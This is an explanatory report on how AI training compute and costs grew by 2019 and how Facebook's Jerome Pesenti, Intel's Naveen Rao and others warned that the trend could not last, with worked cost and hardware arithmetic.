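# Industry reactions in 2019 to rising AI compute costs

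## How fast the cost of training AI models was growing by 2019

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. From 2012 to 2017, the largest AI projects used roughly ten times more of it each year. Chips were getting cheaper far too slowly to offset this growth, so costs rose. In 2019, Facebook's head of AI and Intel's head of AI products warned that the growth could not continue. OpenAI, a research laboratory that had started as a nonprofit, instead changed its legal form so that it could take investors' money, then took $1 billion from Microsoft to pay for far larger projects.

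It takes some work to determine how much training AI models cost by 2019, and whether that cost was still growing tenfold a year when people in the industry disagreed about it.

### Training runs and how to measure them

These models are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, engineers feed it examples, measure the error in its output, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this many millions of times. The whole computation is called a training run.

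The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training a language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule. For each token, the model does roughly two operations per parameter to process it, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out the corrections. A developer who doubles both the size of the model and the amount of training text therefore needs four times the compute.

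OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days because totals in FLOP are unwieldy. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 10^20 operations. Like the kilowatt-hour, it is a rate multiplied by a time.

Developers kept making runs larger because larger runs kept producing better models. In *The Cost of Training NLP Models*, Sharir, Peleg and Shoham (2020) of the Israeli company AI21 Labs gave roughly this explanation for language models, writing that researchers had adopted the brute-force approach because nothing else performed as well. Language suited this approach because training text is plentiful and a network can learn from it by predicting hidden words, so nobody has to label the data by hand. But Sharir and colleagues knew of no formula for how many FLOP a given level of performance would require, and the returns could be poor. *Energy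 and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) describes an automated search for better network designs at Google that improved English-to-German translation by 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, for about $150,000 of computing.

### OpenAI's count

Most discussion of the trend in 2019 traced back to OpenAI's blog post *AI and compute* (May 2018). The post charts fifteen systems, from the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs that Google's laboratory DeepMind announced in late 2017. OpenAI chose systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail from their developers for an estimate. It counted only the compute used to train one model because it thought this number was most likely to track how powerful the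 best models were.

Where a paper described the network fully, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and by the training time, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. AlexNet shows how closely the two methods could agree. Its developers had trained it for five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs), each capable of 0.00158 petaflops:

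2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

Counting operations put the compute used to train AlexNet at 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much. If compute had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold. The line of best fit through all the models plotted showed compute doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI's post "AI and Compute" first gave this figure as 3.5 months, and AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on AI forecasting, preserves the original wording, with 3.43 in the chart's caption.

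A doubling time of 3.4 months means 12 / 3.4 ≈ 3.53 doublings a year, which is growth by a factor of 2^3.53 ≈ 11.5. A doubling time of 3.5 months gives a factor of 10.8. OpenAI rounded to "a factor of 10 each year", which is the source of the tenfold figure that people repeated in 2019.

OpenAI's estimate of the growth rate depends more on which systems it included than on measurement error. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and a threefold error at one end of a 300,000-fold rise would change the doubling time by only about a third of a month. But the estimate depends heavily on a few very large training runs at the end of the period. Without DeepMind's game programs, the largest remaining run is Google's 2016 translation system, at 79 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI got that figure by multiplying its calculation by about thirty, as a rough allowance for the larger dataset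 used for the production version.

OpenAI attributed the growth in training compute mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were "willing to pay the economic cost of doing so", though better chips had also helped. It expected cost to end the trend eventually. But it thought the end might be some way off, because companies still used most of their neural-network compute to run models and could shift some of those chips to training, and because the world's yearly hardware budget was about $1 trillion. It concluded that nobody should be confident the trend would stop in the short term.

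### From operations to dollars

Two months later Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put prices on the trend. Over the long run the price of a fixed amount of computing had fallen tenfold every four years. More recently it had taken about twelve years to fall that far, and the slowing of Moore's law was one reason people gave in 2019 for expecting little help from cheaper chips. A tenfold fall in four years means that prices shrink by a factor of 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.78 a year, and a tenfold fall in twelve years by 10^(1/12) ≈ 1.21. Dividing the growth in compute by the fall in price gives the growth in cost:

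- with fast-falling prices, 11.5 / 1.78 ≈ 6.5 times a year
- with slow-falling prices, 11.5 / 1.21 ≈ 9.5 times a year

The range is reasonably consistent with later research. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses a GPU price trend equivalent to a tenfold change in about eight years.

Carey's own figures are a little lower, with cost rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, or by a factor of about five to eight each year. Part of the gap comes from using a compute doubling time of 3.5 months. The rest comes from a slip in a footnote, where Carey subtracted the yearly fall in prices from the number of years per tenfold rise in compute (0.97) instead of the number of tenfold rises per year (1.03). The error has little effect because both numbers are close to one.

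Carey based the starting cost on AlphaGo Zero, the largest project on the chart. Its final run would have cost $35 million at Google's public rental rate. Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of that, or about $3 million, and allowed up to $10 million for the whole project. Carey then set two generous ceilings. A technology company might spend $20 billion on one project, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the same share as the Manhattan Project.

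At Carey's growth rates, companies' spending would rise 2,000-fold, from $10 million to their ceiling of $20 billion, in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The government would reach its own ceiling after five or six. If specialised chips made computing a thousand times cheaper on top of the normal trend, the growth could continue for another three or four years. Carey therefore concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years, and that it would end sooner if AI research turned out to be worth less than people hoped.

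The argument involves two claims. The first is that compute or its cost cannot keep growing as fast as it has. The second is that costs are near a limit on what any company can or will spend on a training run. Carey derived the first claim from a rather loose version of the second, which was enough because costs were growing so fast that the exact limit hardly mattered. Lowering the limit tenfold, to $2 billion, would make companies reach it only 1.1 to 1.4 years earlier. The growth rate matters much more. If costs tripled each year, they would take seven years to grow by the same factor of 2,000.

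Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had recently told a House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years with existing hardware technology. Carey called this bold. Five years of growth at 6.5 times a year, the slow end of the range, would turn a $10 million cost into about $116 billion.

Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, took the same data as a reason to expect less from AI. According to *On AI and Compute*, a forum post of March 2019, he argued that because people already knew how much AI had improved, learning that the improvement had taken 300,000 times more compute should make them expect less progress from each further increase. His argument is close to the claim that a larger training run would not be worth its cost even to someone able to pay for it. The forum post resists the conclusion because nobody can measure AI's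 progress precisely enough to say how little improvement the extra compute had produced.

### What the largest runs cost

Carey was extrapolating, and estimates for actual training runs of the period are much smaller. Outsiders made these estimates by multiplying published training times by rental prices. Synced (2019), a technology news site, gathered several that June, and *An Overview on Language Models* (2023) lists others.

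| System | Developer and date | Estimated cost of one final run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind, October 2017 | about $3 million | Carey |
| BERT-Large | Google, October 2018 | $6,912 | Synced |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, February 2019 | $12,902 to $43,008 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Grover-Mega | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI, May 2019 | $25,000 | Synced |
| XLNet-Large | Carnegie Mellon and Google, June 2019 | $245,000 | *An Overview on Language Models* |
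| T5, largest version | Google, October 2019 | well above $1.3 million | Sharir and colleagues |

These numbers are rough. Google rented out TPUs, the AI chips it designs, in boards of four. Strubell and colleagues appear to have used the price of a whole board for each of GPT-2's 32 chips, which would make their figure four times too high. They also give a much larger figure of up to $3.2 million for the translation search at Google, but that is for a hypothetical search on rented GPUs. They estimate that the search would cost $44,000 to $147,000 on TPUs.

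Even so, the table does not show tenfold annual growth from AlphaGo Zero. Two years on the trend would have multiplied its compute by about 130. *On AI and Compute* estimated that a project on the trend would cost around $700 million by late 2019, and acknowledged that the industry might already have fallen behind. Judging by published work, it had. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that DeepMind presented in 2019, was among the largest runs of that year, and alexlyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, put it at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI treats the Go programs as outliers that make later large runs look less extreme, and its *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that growth slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018. Companies may have made larger runs that they never described.

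For language models, the estimated cost of a top training run rose nearly two hundredfold in a single year, from about $7,000 for BERT-Large to more than $1.3 million for T5. This growth was far steeper than OpenAI's trend line, but it started from such a low cost that it could continue for a while before becoming a significant expense for a large company.

### One run and the whole bill

Each figure in the table covers one successful training run. It excludes the earlier failed attempts, trials of different settings and smaller test models, and how much these add depends heavily on the size of the model. Strubell and colleagues had complete logs for one of their own models, a small program for analysing sentences. Training it once cost $52 to $175 at cloud prices. Developing it took 4,789 jobs over about six months and cost $103,000 to $350,000, about two thousand times as much.

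Developers of large models could not afford such a ratio on a million-dollar run, so they did most of their trial and error on small models. For T5, Sharir and colleagues assumed two or three full-size runs and hundreds of small ones, and estimated that the project cost perhaps $10 million, less than eight times the cost of a single full-size run. Cottier and colleagues, drawing on later language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, estimated that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

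The cost of a training run also depends on whether the developer buys or rents the chips. A run uses up only a small part of their working life, and Cottier and colleagues find that buying the hardware for a large run costs ten to a hundred times more than the share of its value that the run uses up. In 2018, OpenAI likewise estimated that the hardware behind the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that the runs themselves cost much less. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the machines behind AlphaGo Zero, which other projects shared, cost up to $35 million. Renting avoids the purchase but costs more per hour, about twice as much on average by Cottier and colleagues' estimates.

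Google could use its chips across many projects and products. The $10 million for T5 was about 0.06% of its 2017 research and development budget of $16.6 billion. A laboratory without a business that size had to rent machines or find someone to pay for them. Sharir and colleagues thought that few companies, and very few startups, could afford a project like T5.

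## Facebook's warning that companies could not afford much more

Facebook was one of the few companies that could afford a project like T5, but Jerome Pesenti, its vice president of AI, thought that it too was close to the limit of what it could spend. He ran both Facebook's research laboratory and the teams that put AI into its products. He had previously held senior posts on IBM's Watson team and at BenevolentAI, a British company that uses AI to look for new drugs. On 11 July 2019, he spoke at Transform, a conference run by the technology news site VentureBeat.

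### The July 2019 talk

Pesenti told the audience that the growing amount of compute needed for powerful AI systems was "keeping me up at night" (VentureBeat, 2019). Companies like Facebook and Google could afford only so much compute for one experiment, he said, and "we are reaching that already". He cited OpenAI's finding that the compute behind the best systems had grown tenfold each year since 2012, and said that keeping up that pace was "just not possible". He expected companies to continue using more compute and gaining from it, but said "it will go slower".

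Carey's argument combined a rate claim, that growth this fast cannot last, with a level claim, that companies are near the most they can or will spend on a run. Garfinkel's was closer to a value claim, that a larger run would not be worth its cost. In these terms, Pesenti's argument looks like this:

1. The compute behind the best systems has been growing tenfold a year (OpenAI's measurement).
2. Companies as rich as Facebook and Google are already close to the most they can afford for one experiment (a level claim).
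3. More compute still makes systems better.
4. Companies will therefore use more compute each year, but not ten times more (a rate claim).

As with Carey's forecast, Pesenti's conclusion that tenfold growth had to end soon is much safer than the spending limit he based it on. The conclusion could be right even if the limit was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Pesenti's claim about the level of spending affects how soon and how sharply growth in compute would slow. If spending on an experiment has already reached its limit, compute can grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper. On the two price trends that Carey used, compute would grow 1.2 to 1.8 times a year, or between 2.6 and 18 times over five years. OpenAI's trend, rounded to tenfold a year, would give 100,000 times over the same period. Any rate in between would count as "slower", and Pesenti gave no growth rate. VentureBeat's report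 does not give a dollar figure for the limit or make clear whether an "experiment" was one training run or a whole project, including failed attempts.

In his July talk, Pesenti granted that more compute still brought gains, but complained that the bill was becoming too large. *Green AI*, a paper from the same month in 2019, gives an example from Facebook, where researchers had trained an image-recognition model on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase in data added roughly the same number of percentage points. A company on such a curve keeps gaining accuracy, but each further step costs about ten times as much as the last. *Green AI* calls buying accuracy this way "Red AI" and urges researchers to value efficiency instead, which comes closer than Pesenti did to questioning whether the gains are worth the money.

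### Pluribus

In VentureBeat's paraphrase, he proposed innovating in software and making better use of hardware and software instead of relying on brute force. The article's example is Pluribus, a poker program that Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University had announced that same day. Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em after training that cost about $150.

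Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built Pluribus, described in *Science* how they kept it so cheap. The program started by playing at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it went back over one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse the other actions would have done. It added these differences to a running total for each action, called regret, and from then on chose actions with higher regret more often. Brown and Sandholm gave the early hands less weight as training went on, because random play is poor evidence. In 95% of rounds, the program also skipped actions that had already proved very bad.

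The full game has far too many situations to work through one by one. A player may bet any whole number of dollars from $100 to $10,000, but there is little difference between betting $200 and $201, so Pluribus considers at most fourteen sizes at a time. When it plans for later rounds, it also treats similar hands, such as a nine-high and a ten-high straight, as the same hand. Training on this simplified game produces a rough plan. During a match, the program improves on the plan by searching a few moves ahead, assuming that beyond that point each player may follow either the plan or one of three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. Brown and Sandholm's 2017 two-player program, Libratus, had to search to the end of the hand, which becomes impractical with six players.

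Training Pluribus took eight days on a single 64-core server. Brown and Sandholm report 12,400 core-hours and a cost of $144 at the discounted rates that cloud companies charge for spare machines. *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros* (Kahn, 2019) gives 128,400 core-hours, which must be a slip, since that would have taken the server almost three months. Libratus had needed about 15 million core-hours, according to Carnegie Mellon University, or some 1,200 times as many as Pluribus. In 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds a hand (a big blind is one of the compulsory opening bets). That is a very high win rate at this level, though the standard error was 0.025.

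Facebook AI (2019) called Pluribus "powerful evidence" that new approaches with modest resources could drive leading research, and contrasted it with other recent milestones that had cost millions of dollars to train. *Upping the Ante*, a newsletter article, compared Pluribus's $144 cost with the $10,000 or more that a state-of-the-art language model could cost.

### Does a poker program say anything about language models?

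Pluribus shows that a better algorithm can save an enormous amount of compute. According to Facebook AI, the earlier methods could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much. But Pluribus needed so little mostly because of features of poker. The rules allow a perfect simulation, so a computer can deal a hand, play it out and count the chips as many times as needed, using very little compute each time. A player's two hidden cards allow only 1,326 combinations. A program can also treat nearly identical bets as the same and lose very little.

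These shortcuts have no equivalent in language, where one changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, no rule determines who has won a conversation, and a model has to learn a great deal about the world from its training text. Pluribus also used no neural network or GPUs, so it was not a cheaper version of the systems whose costs worried Pesenti. Even in poker, Brown and Sandholm expected that the program would have played better with more memory and computation.

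Noam Brown, the paper's first author, later moved to OpenAI. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space interview, he said that the poker techniques break down as the number of hidden possibilities grows. He said that Stratego, a board game in which each side has forty hidden pieces, needs a different approach, and that extending the poker methods to such games would still not produce language models with superhuman programming ability. In a slide from *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 Stanford lecture, Brown attributes AI's progress since 2019 primarily to "scaling data and compute".

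The poker programs' idea of computing for longer before acting did turn out to matter for language models, and OpenAI's reasoning models use it. But Brown told Latent Space that a model needs a certain level of ability before the extra computation helps, and that the same approach would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2. Developers had to pay for the large training runs first. Brown also thought that larger training runs alone would reach an economic limit before they produced superintelligence, so he shared some of Pesenti's worry, though about a far higher level of spending.

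Clever design was still greatly reducing the cost of training six years after Pluribus, though again in a game. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program whose developers trained its main models on sixteen GPUs for a week and a second set on four GPUs for four days. DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train at 2025 prices.

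*PokerSkill* (2026) later reported expert-level poker play from general language models that had no special poker training and only a library of poker advice to consult. The tests ran to at least 5,000 hands, and GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a hand. Playing 5,000 hands therefore cost about $1,500, ten times the cost of training Pluribus.

### "Hit the wall"

Pesenti returned to the subject in a December 2019 interview with WIRED, this time giving figures. He said the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold each year, and that one might now be "in seven figures" ($1 million to $10 million). But "it's not going to go to nine or 10 figures", he said, because "nobody can afford that". Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP* and Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* both quote these remarks.

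This is a claim about the level of cost, that no company would spend $100 million on an experiment. In July he had said that companies were already reaching the most they could afford, whereas he now allowed that the cost could rise by a factor of ten to a hundred before it reached the limit. Yet he also told WIRED that at some point "we're going to hit the wall" and that "in many ways we already have". Becker's Hospital Review quotes him as saying that not every area of AI had reached the limit of scaling, but that in most of them researchers now had to think about optimisation and "cost benefit". Here he comes a little closer to a claim about value, because "cost benefit" concerns whether the result is worth the expense as well as whether the company can pay.

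Pesenti had also changed what was growing tenfold, from compute in July to cost in December. Cost rises more slowly than compute, and Cottier and colleagues later estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At tenfold growth, a run costing between $1 million and $10 million reaches $100 million in one to two years. At 2.4 times a year, it takes between two and a half and five. The slower figure supports his claim about the rate of growth, since cost was already growing by well below tenfold when he spoke. It doesn't support his claim about the level of cost, and only delays the point at which that claim could be tested. Companies did eventually go past $100 million, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions.

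Some of the coverage treated a warning about cost as a judgment on the whole field. Mic concluded that AI "as we know it may be reaching its ceiling". But Pesenti also said in the same interview that "the field is still progressing fast". Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (5 December 2019) includes this remark, although its headline suggests the opposite.

### A reply, and a milder version of the worry

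Analytics India Magazine's *Facebook's AI Head Is Wrong. No, We Will NOT Hit The Wall* argued that researchers always overcome such obstacles. It pointed to Google's quantum computing work, to the AI chips that Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Intel were developing, and to open-source software as a way for companies to share research costs.

None of this weakens Pesenti's argument much. Google's quantum demonstration that year solved one specially chosen problem and was no help in training neural networks. Better chips let companies buy more computing on a fixed budget, but they would have to become ten times cheaper every year to keep OpenAI's trend going. Open-source software saves programmers' time, but a company that uses it still has to pay for the chips. The article also concedes that rising costs will hold AI development back, and it omits the simplest objection, that companies might decide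 to spend more.

A more common fear was that AI research would become too expensive for everyone except the richest companies and governments, shutting out startups, universities and students. *Giant Models Bankrupt Research* describes this fear, which fits the costs in 2019 much better than Pesenti's bolder claim that the richest companies would be shut out too.

### What Facebook could afford, and what it wanted

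Pesenti's claim that "nobody can afford that" was false if it meant that no company had the cash. Fortune (2019) reported that Facebook earned nearly $17 billion in revenue and almost $7 billion in profit in the last quarter of 2018, which is about $75 million in profit a day. A $10 million experiment would have cost it about three hours' profit, a $100 million one about a day and a third's, and a $1 billion one just under two weeks'.

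Facebook's warning makes more sense if the company has to buy the machines. At the ratios that Cottier and colleagues found, a $100 million run could require $1 billion to $10 billion of equipment, which would be a significant expense even for Facebook. But the company could use the machines for other work afterwards, so the expense is a reason to consider the purchase carefully and is far from proof that no company could afford it.

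The better explanation is that Facebook had no use for such a run. Its money came from advertising, and its AI supported that business by choosing which advertisements to show, recommending posts, and finding hate speech and faked videos among the posts of more than two billion people. *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?* (Kahn, 2020) reports that Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, judged the research laboratory by its effect on Facebook's products, although he gave it more time than he would give a product team. Pesenti listed four commercial successes from the laboratory: the programming tool PyTorch, an image-recognition system, automatic translation, and the language model RoBERTa, which helped to moderate content. Such work can repay an experiment costing a few million dollars. It is much harder to see how slightly better moderation would repay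 one costing a hundred times more, especially when Facebook would then have to run the larger model on billions of posts.

A company could justify such a sum more easily if it expected to create something altogether new. OpenAI and DeepMind both said they were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-like or greater abilities in all areas. Yann LeCun had founded Facebook's laboratory in 2013 with a similar goal, but Pesenti disliked the idea. "I don't believe in AGI," he told Kahn. "I think it is a bad term." He did not think human intelligence was a single general-purpose system, and he preferred narrower goals, such as software that could carry a skill from one task to another or learn from less data. Facebook's finances did not force it to take this view. The company, now called Meta, still made its money from advertising in 2025, when *Meta Superintelligence*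 (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) described it as a "$100B annual cashflow ad machine". By January 2026 the investor Michael Burry was attacking it for spending too much on AI infrastructure (Fortune, 2026).

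## The chip makers' warning that hardware could not keep up

In his July talk, Pesenti worried about what companies could afford. Four months later, Naveen Rao, who ran Intel's AI products group, warned about the limits of hardware. Rao had co-founded Nervana Systems, a startup that designed chips for neural networks, and joined Intel when it bought the company in 2016. "We're reaching a breaking point in terms of computational hardware and memory," he said in Intel's press release for its AI Summit in San Francisco on 12 November (Intel, 2019).

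Rao's evidence was the growth in model size. The slides for his keynote, *AI Delivered at Intel Scale*, chart the number of parameters on a scale from 26 million to a trillion, with the label "Exponential growth ~10X per year". According to The Next Platform, a site that covers high-end computing, Rao told the audience he had never seen an exponential like it.

Rao's tenfold figure resembles OpenAI's, but Rao was counting parameters, while OpenAI had measured compute, which also depends on the amount of training text. Rao's rate also fits only the most recent models. BERT-Large had about 0.3 billion parameters in October 2018 and T5 had 11 billion a year later, a rise of more than thirtyfold. But in an interview with SiliconANGLE, *Intel's focus on AI maturation guides its data center strategy* (2020), Rao recalled that 10 or 20 million parameters had been very large in 2013. Tenfold annual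 growth from there would have produced models with at least 10 trillion parameters by 2019, whereas the rise to 11 billion was about threefold a year.

His warning was also milder than "breaking point" suggests. AIwire's *Intel AI Summit* quotes him as saying that demand for compute was doubling about every 3.5 months, which "cannot be accomplished efficiently with today's architectures". ServeTheHome (2019), reporting from the event, wrote that Intel saw room for growth to continue at the tenfold rate for a long time. His warning was about existing architectures, so growth could continue if customers bought different chips, such as those Intel was launching that day.

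### Why a large model has to be split

A training chip works on numbers held in its own fast memory. Nvidia's V100, the leading GPU of 2019, had at most 32 GB. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters take up only 3 GB at two bytes each, so the model looks as if it should fit with plenty of room to spare. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, explain why it does not. They worked at Microsoft, which was soon to build a supercomputer for OpenAI. The usual training method stores several numbers for every parameter:

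- 2 bytes for the parameter, rounded to 16 bits so that the chip can work faster
- 2 bytes for the gradient, the correction that the latest examples call for
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter, since many corrections are too small to register on the rounded one
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which help to set the size of the next adjustment

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, a convention that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. GPT-2 therefore needs 24 GB. The chip must also store intermediate results while it processes each batch of text. Rajbhandari and colleagues put these at 60 GB for a batch of 32 passages, or about 8 GB if the chip discards most of them and recomputes them later. Even the lower figure brings the total to 32 GB, which fills the chip, and in practice standard software ran out of memory at 1.4 billion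 parameters.

The same sum shows how quickly the problem grew. The table leaves out intermediate results, so the real numbers of chips would be higher.

| Model | Parameters | Parameters alone | Training, at 16 bytes each | 32 GB chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 24 GB | 1 |
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia, September 2019) | 8.3 billion | 17 GB | 133 GB | 5 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 22 GB | 176 GB | 6 |
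| A model near the top of Rao's scale | 100 billion | 200 GB | 1,600 GB | 50 |
| A model at the top | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 16,000 GB | 500 |

### Why twice the chips do not give twice the speed

Adding chips is fairly easy when the model fits on one chip. Each chip holds a complete copy and works on different examples, and the chips average their corrections once per step. A model that doesn't fit must be split across chips, which then have to coordinate much more closely.

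Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, describe one way to split a language model across chips. Each layer of the model multiplies its input by large grids of parameters. They gave each of eight chips a slice of every grid, so each chip could work out only part of a layer's result. The chips then had to add their parts together and share the total before any could go on. This happens four times per layer in every training step, twice as the text passes forward through the network and twice as the corrections pass back.

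Their largest model has 72 layers and represents each token as 3,072 numbers. Each group of eight chips handled 8 passages of 1,024 tokens at a time, or 8,192 tokens. The amount of data to add up was therefore:

8,192 tokens × 3,072 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 50 MB per exchange

72 layers × 4 = 288 exchanges per step

With the standard method, each of N chips sends and receives 2 × (N − 1) / N times the amount of data. For eight chips, that is 1.75 × 50 MB × 288, or about 25 GB per step. The arithmetic takes 6 × 8.3 billion × 8,192 ≈ 4.1 × 10^14 operations. Shoeybi and colleagues measured 39 trillion operations per second on a single chip. At that speed, eight chips need 1.3 seconds to do the arithmetic.

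How long chips sit idle waiting for data from each other depends on the links between them. The next table compares one ordinary 100-gigabit network link per chip (12.5 GB per second) with the sixteen links on Intel's new training chip (224 GB per second in total). The comparison assumes that chips do no arithmetic while exchanging data and that the links run at full speed.

| | 8 chips | 16 chips |
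|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.31 s | 0.65 s |
| Exchanges over the slow link | 2.03 s | 2.17 s |
| Whole step, slow link | 3.34 s | 2.83 s |
| Exchanges over the fast links | 0.11 s | 0.12 s |
| Whole step, fast links | 1.42 s | 0.78 s |

Doubling the number of chips halves the arithmetic each one does but slightly increases the data each one has to exchange. Training becomes only 18% faster on the slow link, compared with about 80% faster on the fast links.

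Real systems behaved similarly. Shoeybi and colleagues kept each group of eight chips inside one server, where the links are fast, and ran 64 groups side by side. The 512 chips did the work of about 390 running at the single-chip speed, an efficiency of 76%. Rajbhandari and colleagues used the same software to spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers with sixteen chips each. Speed fell to about 5 trillion operations per second per chip, less than 5% of the hardware's theoretical maximum, and the 32 chips together did the work of about four.

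### A limit that better design could raise

A company that has spent its budget can only find more money or wait for prices to fall. If the limit is memory and slow links, engineers can also redesign the chips, the network or the software, and everyone who buys the new design benefits.

*ZeRO* used software to reduce the memory needed on each chip. When every chip holds a complete copy of the model, they all store the same 16 bytes per parameter. Rajbhandari and colleagues divided this data among the chips, which fetch the missing pieces from one another as needed. With 64 chips, a 7.5-billion-parameter model takes up 1.9 GB on each instead of 120 GB, but the method requires 50% more communication. By 2020 the team was running 100-billion-parameter models on 400 GPUs at more than 38 trillion operations per second per GPU, close to the speed of Nvidia's single chip.

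Microsoft's 2019 paper "ZeRO" reported that a trillion-parameter model would fit in the memory of 1,024 GPUs but could take more than a year to train. Once memory is no longer the limit, training faster requires buying more chips, so cost becomes the constraint again.

In April 2021, seventeen months after Rao's talk, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues reported running a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs at 52% of their theoretical peak, in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*. They divided the work by slicing each layer, giving different layers to different chips, and running several copies of the whole arrangement on different text. They timed training steps and did not train the model to completion, but they had dealt with the memory and communication problem at the top of Rao's scale.

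Physical limits on the chips were harder to design around. Carey Kloss, who headed Intel's work on training chips, told The Next Platform that a chip package could hardly be larger than 70 by 70 millimetres. The circuits that connect a chip to its neighbours already filled its edges, and each connection was nearing its top speed. Server racks could also supply only a limited amount of power. Kloss expected it to get "harder to continue scaling at this kind of pace". If each chip improves more slowly, developers need more chips, and the connections between them become even more important.

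### What Google and Nvidia concluded

Others in the industry started from the same demand, and from the premise that Moore's law was ending. In November 2019, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, wrote in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* that the performance of general-purpose processors had doubled every 1.5 years until 2003, but that engineers now expected the next doubling to take 20 years (Dean, 2019). He compared this with OpenAI's doubling time of 3.43 months. The comparison overstates the gap, because developers trained their models on GPUs and TPUs, which were improving faster. But better chips explained only a small part of the growth in compute. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2020) put the total gain from moving to GPUs at about 35-fold.

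Dean called this an exciting time for computer hardware. Google had already faced such a shortage early in the 2010s, when its engineers estimated that running a better speech-recognition system on ordinary processors would mean doubling the number of computers in its data centres. They designed the TPU instead, and the first version was 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and processors of its day. By 2019 Google was linking 1,024 TPUs into a single machine. Dean wanted future models to use only a small part of themselves on each input, perhaps two or three "experts" out of 2,048. In an earlier experiment at Google, this approach had made training about nine times more efficient.

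Dean's colleague Cliff Young, who worked on the TPU, was gloomier when he spoke at the SEMICON West trade show in July. "Even Google will reach limits to how we can scale data centers," he said, according to a ZDNet report that Crypto ID reposted. This is closer to a claim about the level of costs than anything Rao said, though Young was talking about whole data centres and gave no figure. He wanted chip companies to design new hardware with Google, and suggested computing with light, with analog circuits, or inside memory. *AI Seeks New Moore's Law* (Merritt, 2019) describes the talk as an invitation to build a new kind of AI computer. Young spoke as a customer, and Google stood to gain if its suppliers paid for some of that research.

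Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave the bluntest warning in March, saying that without more capable hardware "progress in AI will really slow down". MIT Technology Review's *The next AI explosion will be defined by the chips we build* (2019) reports that he suggested more specialised chips, fewer calculations and analog circuits. Dally thought specialised chips might be up to 20% more efficient than GPUs, far less than Google had gained from its first TPU. A low figure suited Nvidia, which sold the GPUs, but it also had a technical basis, because Nvidia had added circuits for the same kind of arithmetic to its own chips since the first TPU. Dally expected more from skipping calculations, and said that Nvidia's researchers had left out about 90% of them with no loss of accuracy.

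None of these remedies could have kept up with the trend for long. If demand doubles every 3.5 months, a 20% gain offsets less than one month of growth, and a tenfold saving offsets about a year. Dean noted that a new chip takes 18 to 24 months to design, make and install. Demand would grow 35 to 116 times in that period. In his 2025 slides, Norm Jouppi, who led the design of the first TPU, similarly compared the end of the old gains in chip design with models growing at "10X/Year".

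### Intel's product and what became of it

Rao then said in the press release that purpose-built hardware "like Intel Nervana NNPs" was necessary for progress to continue. The NNP-T chip was for training models, and the NNP-I was for running them. The Next Platform called the growth in model size, and the resulting need to link many chips, "the business case" for both. Intel expected $3.5 billion in AI revenue that year and wanted customers to believe that demand would keep rising.

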